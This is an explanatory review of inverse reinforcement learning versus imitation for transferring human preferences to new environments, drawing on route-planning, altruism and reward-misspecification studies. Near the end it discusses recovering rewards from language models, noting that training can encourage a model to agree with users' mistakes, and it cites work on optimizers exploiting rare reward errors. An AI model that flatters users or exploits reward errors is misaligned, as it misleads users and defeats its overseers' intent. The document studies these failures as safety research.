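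None of these studies closed a street and compared a clone with a planner that used a learned reward. The planner would certainly find a legal route if the closure were included in its road map, but drivers might choose a different one. When a busy bridge closes, thousands of drivers change their routes and slow traffic on the alternatives. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that predicting this response also requires a model of how drivers affect each other through congestion.

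### A new city

The table of rewards used in the parameter count is as useless in a new city as the table of turns. Ziebart and colleagues' 22 weights apply to road features, so they could be used wherever the same road data exist, but the team tested them only around Pittsburgh. Zhao and Liang left new cities to future work.

Barnes and colleagues tested learned rewards outside their training region, and accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences, and they rejected training in one region and using the result worldwide. A reward moved to a new region would also lose its separate values for each road link, which accounted for much of its accuracy. Differences in map data or traffic could also have contributed to the drop. The test didn't include a cloned policy, so we can't tell whether one would have lost more accuracy.

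A feature can also change its meaning between cities. In Shanghai, Zhao and Liang's reward penalized left turns more than right turns. They explain that where traffic keeps to the right, drivers turning left usually wait longer. In Manchester, traffic keeps to the left, so right turns cross oncoming traffic. A planner with the Shanghai reward would avoid the wrong turns there, even if drivers in both cities dislike waiting equally. A reward based on expected waiting time could transfer if the map data included it.

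## What the results imply for learning human values

Some AI safety researchers hope to use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what people care about from what they do, so that an AI system can act on it in situations nobody has demonstrated. The experiments described so far bear on that hope mostly by analogy, because nearly all of them recovered a simple goal, usually from a simulated demonstrator. Even a simple preference can be learned in a form that fails elsewhere. If drivers in Shanghai avoid left turns because they dislike waiting, a reward that penalizes left turns will give the wrong routes in Manchester.

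### Why infer aims at all

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give three reasons to prefer a learned reward to a copied policy: the agent may have to do better than people, it may have to work in a new environment, or people may need to understand what it is pursuing. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, stress the second reason, saying that designers infer a reward instead of cloning the person because they don't know in advance where the system will have to work.

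The underlying idea is that circumstances affect what people do more than what they want. A nurse who moves to a hospital with different equipment has to change many of her movements, but her aims stay mostly the same. Re-optimization can also find actions that no human could demonstrate. For example, a patient can tell that the pain has gone without knowing how to treat it, so a system that pursues recovery might find a treatment that no one knew about.

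The control experiments support this idea, but only narrowly. The disabled ant learned to crawl even though no demonstration showed crawling, which is evidence that re-optimization can produce suitable new behavior. The ant's goal was to run forward, so applying the result to fairness or kindness is reasoning by analogy.

### Why stay close to what people do

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a reward that is rarely wrong can still lead an agent into very bad states. An optimizer goes wherever the reward is highest, including places where it is high by mistake. The "Mirage" reward in the maze was deliberately designed as an example of this, and was wrong only near one spot.

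A copied policy also makes errors, but nothing steers it toward the worst ones. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do and needs to ask less and less often. It proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, there is an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even very advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and rebuts six arguments to the contrary.

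The 2022 guarantee applies relative to a demonstrator who acts in the same environment as the imitator and can answer its questions. In the left-and-right world, a demonstrator present after the swap would go right, but a clone trained before the swap, with nobody to ask, goes left into the pit. Copying keeps a system close to familiar actions, but those actions have the same consequences only while the dynamics stay the same.

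A common compromise is to optimize a reward while penalizing departures from a trusted policy. The usual penalty, called KL regularization, depends on how improbable the agent's choices are under that policy. If the trusted policy takes an action one time in 1,000, the penalty for always taking it is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which a large enough reward can outweigh. Cohen and colleagues, in their paper on rewards that are rarely wrong, note that leading language models are trained this way, with a model that predicts text as the trusted policy. They show that the penalty becomes unreliable when the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. Such a prediction is uncertain in situations where the person has never been observed, so it may assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to something the person would never do. The penalty for always doing it is then 6.9, when it should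 be infinite.

### An experiment on altruism

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to infer something closer to a human value. In the study, 300 US adults played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The participant had a short walk to the onions, and the other cook, secretly a computer program, had a long one. Participants could help by passing onions across, but this left less time for their own soups. In the first round, the 110 Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and the 190 White participants shared 0.14.

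The team used deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a separate reward to each group's play. On a scale where an onion in the player's own pot was worth 1, an onion in the other cook's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward and 0.08 in the White group's. The team then applied both rewards, without further training, to six kitchens with different layouts, and the Latino group's reward favored sharing more strongly in all six.

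They also trained agents on a new task, in which an agent with a regular income could give money to a poorer one. The agent with the Latino group's reward gave more often.

These results are weaker evidence of transfer than they may seem. The score for the new kitchens is the average learned reward for sharing divided by the average learned reward for cooking, so it reflects the reward and not what people would do there. In the donation task, the two agents differed only in whether they valued the other's money at 0.27 or 0.08, so it is unsurprising that the first gave more. No participants played the new kitchens or the donation task. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the agents would be misaligned if people from the two groups turned out to donate differently. The groups also differed in gender as well as culture, since 78 percent of the White participants were women, compared with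 52 percent of the Latino participants.

### What the simulators supplied

The ant's designers could score every policy because they had written the true reward, but nobody has a true reward for altruism. Researchers can ask people about their values, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the answers change with the order of the questions.

Most of the simulated demonstrators were also close to optimal, but people often aren't, even at simple tasks. When Hong and colleagues asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft, the players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were experts could conclude that they wanted to land short of the pad.

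The source and target usually shared a state description, too. In the donation task, Oliveira and colleagues had to specify by hand that "onions in pot" corresponds to "I have the resource". Most of the generalization came from that decision, and people may not see the two situations as alike. They mention a study in which Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

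Re-optimization also requires a safe environment for trial and error. A simulated ant can fall over for millions of steps without harming anyone, but a system that allocates hospital beds cannot learn by trial and error on patients. It would need a model of the hospital, and errors in that model could produce bad policies even if the reward were perfect.

The freedom to vary the dynamics may be the hardest advantage to reproduce. Earlier results that Villin and colleagues build on show that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can resolve much of the uncertainty about the reward that remains after demonstrations under one set of dynamics, but only if the demonstrator's reward stays the same throughout. In the second round of the onion experiment, participants had the long walk, and half of them played with a program that shared its onions. Those participants roughly doubled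 their own sharing in the third round, while those who had received no help shared about as much as before.

One minute of kindness had therefore changed the behavior the team used to infer a value. The participants' values may have changed, or they may always have wanted to pass on help they had received. The reward could not represent the second possibility because the recorded features described only the current state of the kitchen.

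### Preferences or mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions. If an observer in the left-and-right world has watched someone go left before the swap and right after it, reaching the goal both times, at least four explanations fit those actions.

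| Explanation of the person | Before the swap | After the swap | What a helper would pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the goal and chooses well | left | right | the goal |
| Wants to avoid the goal but always picks the worst action | left | right | the pit |
| Wants nothing and follows a fixed routine | left | right | nothing |
| Wants only to perform these particular actions | left | right | the same actions |

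If we assume that the person chooses well, observing them in several environments can show whether they prefer "left" or the goal. Without that assumption, the observations can't show which of the four explanations is right, because all four predict the same choices in every environment.

Real cases are less extreme but have the same structure. Someone who keeps postponing a dental appointment may not care much about their teeth, or may care a great deal but give too much weight to next week's discomfort. A helper should cancel the appointment in the first case and insist on it in the second.

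If every reward remains possible, the helper can't protect itself by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever policy the helper adopts, its loss under some reward is at least half of the worst possible loss. For example, a helper that knows only that either the goal or the pit is good could toss a coin to choose between them, but its average loss would still be half of the worst possible loss.

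Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find that this preference doesn't help infer a person's values. Once a program can generate the person's behavior, it takes very little extra code to describe the person as wanting nothing and simply acting that way. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the code.

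They also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is considerably longer than these, because it has to specify exactly how people go wrong. In one study they cite, irrelevant digits from people's own social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. An acceptable explanation would have to include that difference.

This conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. A long explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behavior, if people work that way. A similar argument would count against using simplicity in physics, where someone could always propose a law that lists everything that happens. But the minus signs remain a problem, because if they add 3 bits to the program, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the correct explanation is only 8 times as probable as its exact opposite.

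Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which observation alone cannot supply. Maximum-entropy methods already make one such assumption, that people choose better actions more often. This was roughly true in most of the simulations because researchers had created the demonstrator by optimizing a reward, so the methods' success there is not evidence that the assumption holds for people.

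### A slightly wrong model of the person

Even if people are roughly rational, our model of them may be slightly wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors are harmless when the environment doesn't change. A model that assumes the person always acts optimally tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, tolerates much more. It leads to the right optimal policy for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes, however their mistakes are distributed.

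None of the standard models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the dynamics that the person is acting on. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that any such error, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true reward. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated.

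For example, suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.90 can receive 900 now and repay 1,000 one step later. The loan is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0 to them, so they take it half the time. An observer who assumes their discount factor is 0.91 calculates that the loan is worth 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10 to them. To explain why they take it so often, the observer infers that borrowing itself is worth 10 to them. A helper using this inferred reward would agree to a loan that pays nothing now and costs 10 later, because 10 − 0.91 × 10 = 0.9 is positive. With sums 100 times larger, the same error of 0.01 would make borrowing seem to be worth 1,000.

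For the dynamics, Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery grid where an attempt to step right moves the agent right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 for an attempt to step right, so they lead to the same behavior on the slippery grid. On a dry grid the diagonal moves never happen, so stepping right earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second. An observer who thinks the grid is dry will conclude that the agent likes going right, but the agent might prefer to go left on a dry grid.

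People often make errors like this. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance events. An observer with a perfect model of the physical world could therefore still be wrong about the dynamics a person believes in.

Small errors in the observed behavior can also reverse the inferred reward. Someone who goes left 51 percent of the time slightly prefers the goal, but an observer who records 49 percent would infer that they slightly prefer the pit.

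These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived reward is enough to establish them. When the error in the discount factor or the dynamics is tiny, the example needs very large rewards that almost cancel, as in the loan. Such examples may be impossible if the true reward has a simpler form. For instance, a reward that depends only on the state could not distinguish straight moves from diagonal ones. But assuming a simpler form helps only if people's values have that form.

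### Replies to the worst case

Hong and colleagues accept that a tiny, contrived bias can ruin the inference, but they doubt that real biases are like that. They prove a more hopeful result for ordinary cases:

expected ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

θ\* stands for the numbers that define the true reward, θ̃ for the inferred ones, and D for how far the assumed behavior differs from the real behavior in the states the person visits. The constant c depends on the models of behavior. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The main condition is that steadily raising a reward cannot make an action less popular and then more popular again. Most of the biases they tested seem to satisfy this, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

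In simulations where people underestimated randomness or cared too much about the near future, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the bias. The test with ten human players gave a similar result. Hong and colleagues trained a clone on the players' landings and treated it as the true human policy. As they moved the observer's model step by step from a near-optimal pilot toward the clone, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

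This evidence comes from real people, but the observer's final model was the human policy itself, which no real observer would have. The unknown reward was also a single number. Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes only one reward fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. The result also limits the error in the inferred reward, but not the loss in a new environment. Hong and colleagues say that the loss cannot be limited without knowing something about that environment, because some dynamics magnify small disagreements.

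Another response is to model human error explicitly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who can see only four squares ahead and walks to a small reward because the larger one is out of sight. An observer using the standard model would infer that the two rewards are about equally good. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Hong and colleagues report that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found it difficult to learn the biases from demonstrations on similar tasks without prior knowledge.

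Armstrong and Mindermann find hope in the fact that people often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. A system could learn from those judgments as well as from behavior. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. The sidewalk robot gives some evidence for this, since it needed far fewer interventions after an operator marked unacceptable paths. But people usually agree about which sidewalk paths are bad and often disagree about moral questions. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn.

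### Rewards recovered from language models

Recent work applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, which either learn from written demonstrations or serve as the demonstrator. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a model learns to reason from expert answers when no program can check whether an answer is right. A critic learns to distinguish the model's answers from the expert's, and the model learns to produce answers that the critic classifies as the expert's. This resembles GAIL, and such a method can succeed without producing a reward that could train another model. Its success would therefore be evidence that imitation with practice works, but would not show that the learned rewards transfer.

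Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use experts' written reasoning to try to learn a reward that scores the reasoning process. They do this because a model that only imitates the text is prone to covariate shift. Solving that problem would not show that the reward also works for another model or subject.

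*IR$^3$* (2026) takes a trained model as the demonstrator. It starts from a baseline model π₀ and a version π_E that developers have trained further on human feedback, and looks for the reward R that explains the difference:

π_E(response) ∝ π₀(response) · exp(R(response)).

The method shows a network one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, and the network learns to pick out the trained model's response. If the baseline agrees with a user's mistake half the time and the trained model does so 80 percent of the time, training has raised the odds of agreeing from 1 to 4. The recovered reward for agreeing is then log 4 ≈ 1.4 higher than for correcting the user. Applied to another model that agrees 20 percent of the time, this reward would raise the odds from 1/4 to 1, so that model would agree half the time. The reward includes whatever the training encouraged, good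 or bad, and the method is meant to expose and reduce unwanted habits such as agreeing with mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is less severe for trained models than for people. Developers know roughly how training turned a reward into behavior, so they know something about the planner. But the recovered reward describes what the training rewarded, which may differ from what people value.

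The win rates reported earlier for *IR$^3$* come from an unchanged setting, so they are evidence that the reward can train a model, but not that it transfers. To test transfer, researchers could freeze the reward, use it to train a different model or the same model on a different kind of task, and compare the result with a copied policy and with independent human judgments.

Even that test might leave out a change in dynamics, which is the change that matters most in this comparison. When a model only writes text, the dynamics are the same for every model and subject, because each action adds a word or part of a word to the existing text. The dynamics change when a model acts through tools, because the same command can be harmless on one computer and delete important files on another. A learned reward that favors the command itself could then fail for the same reason as the source advantages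 in the left-and-right world.
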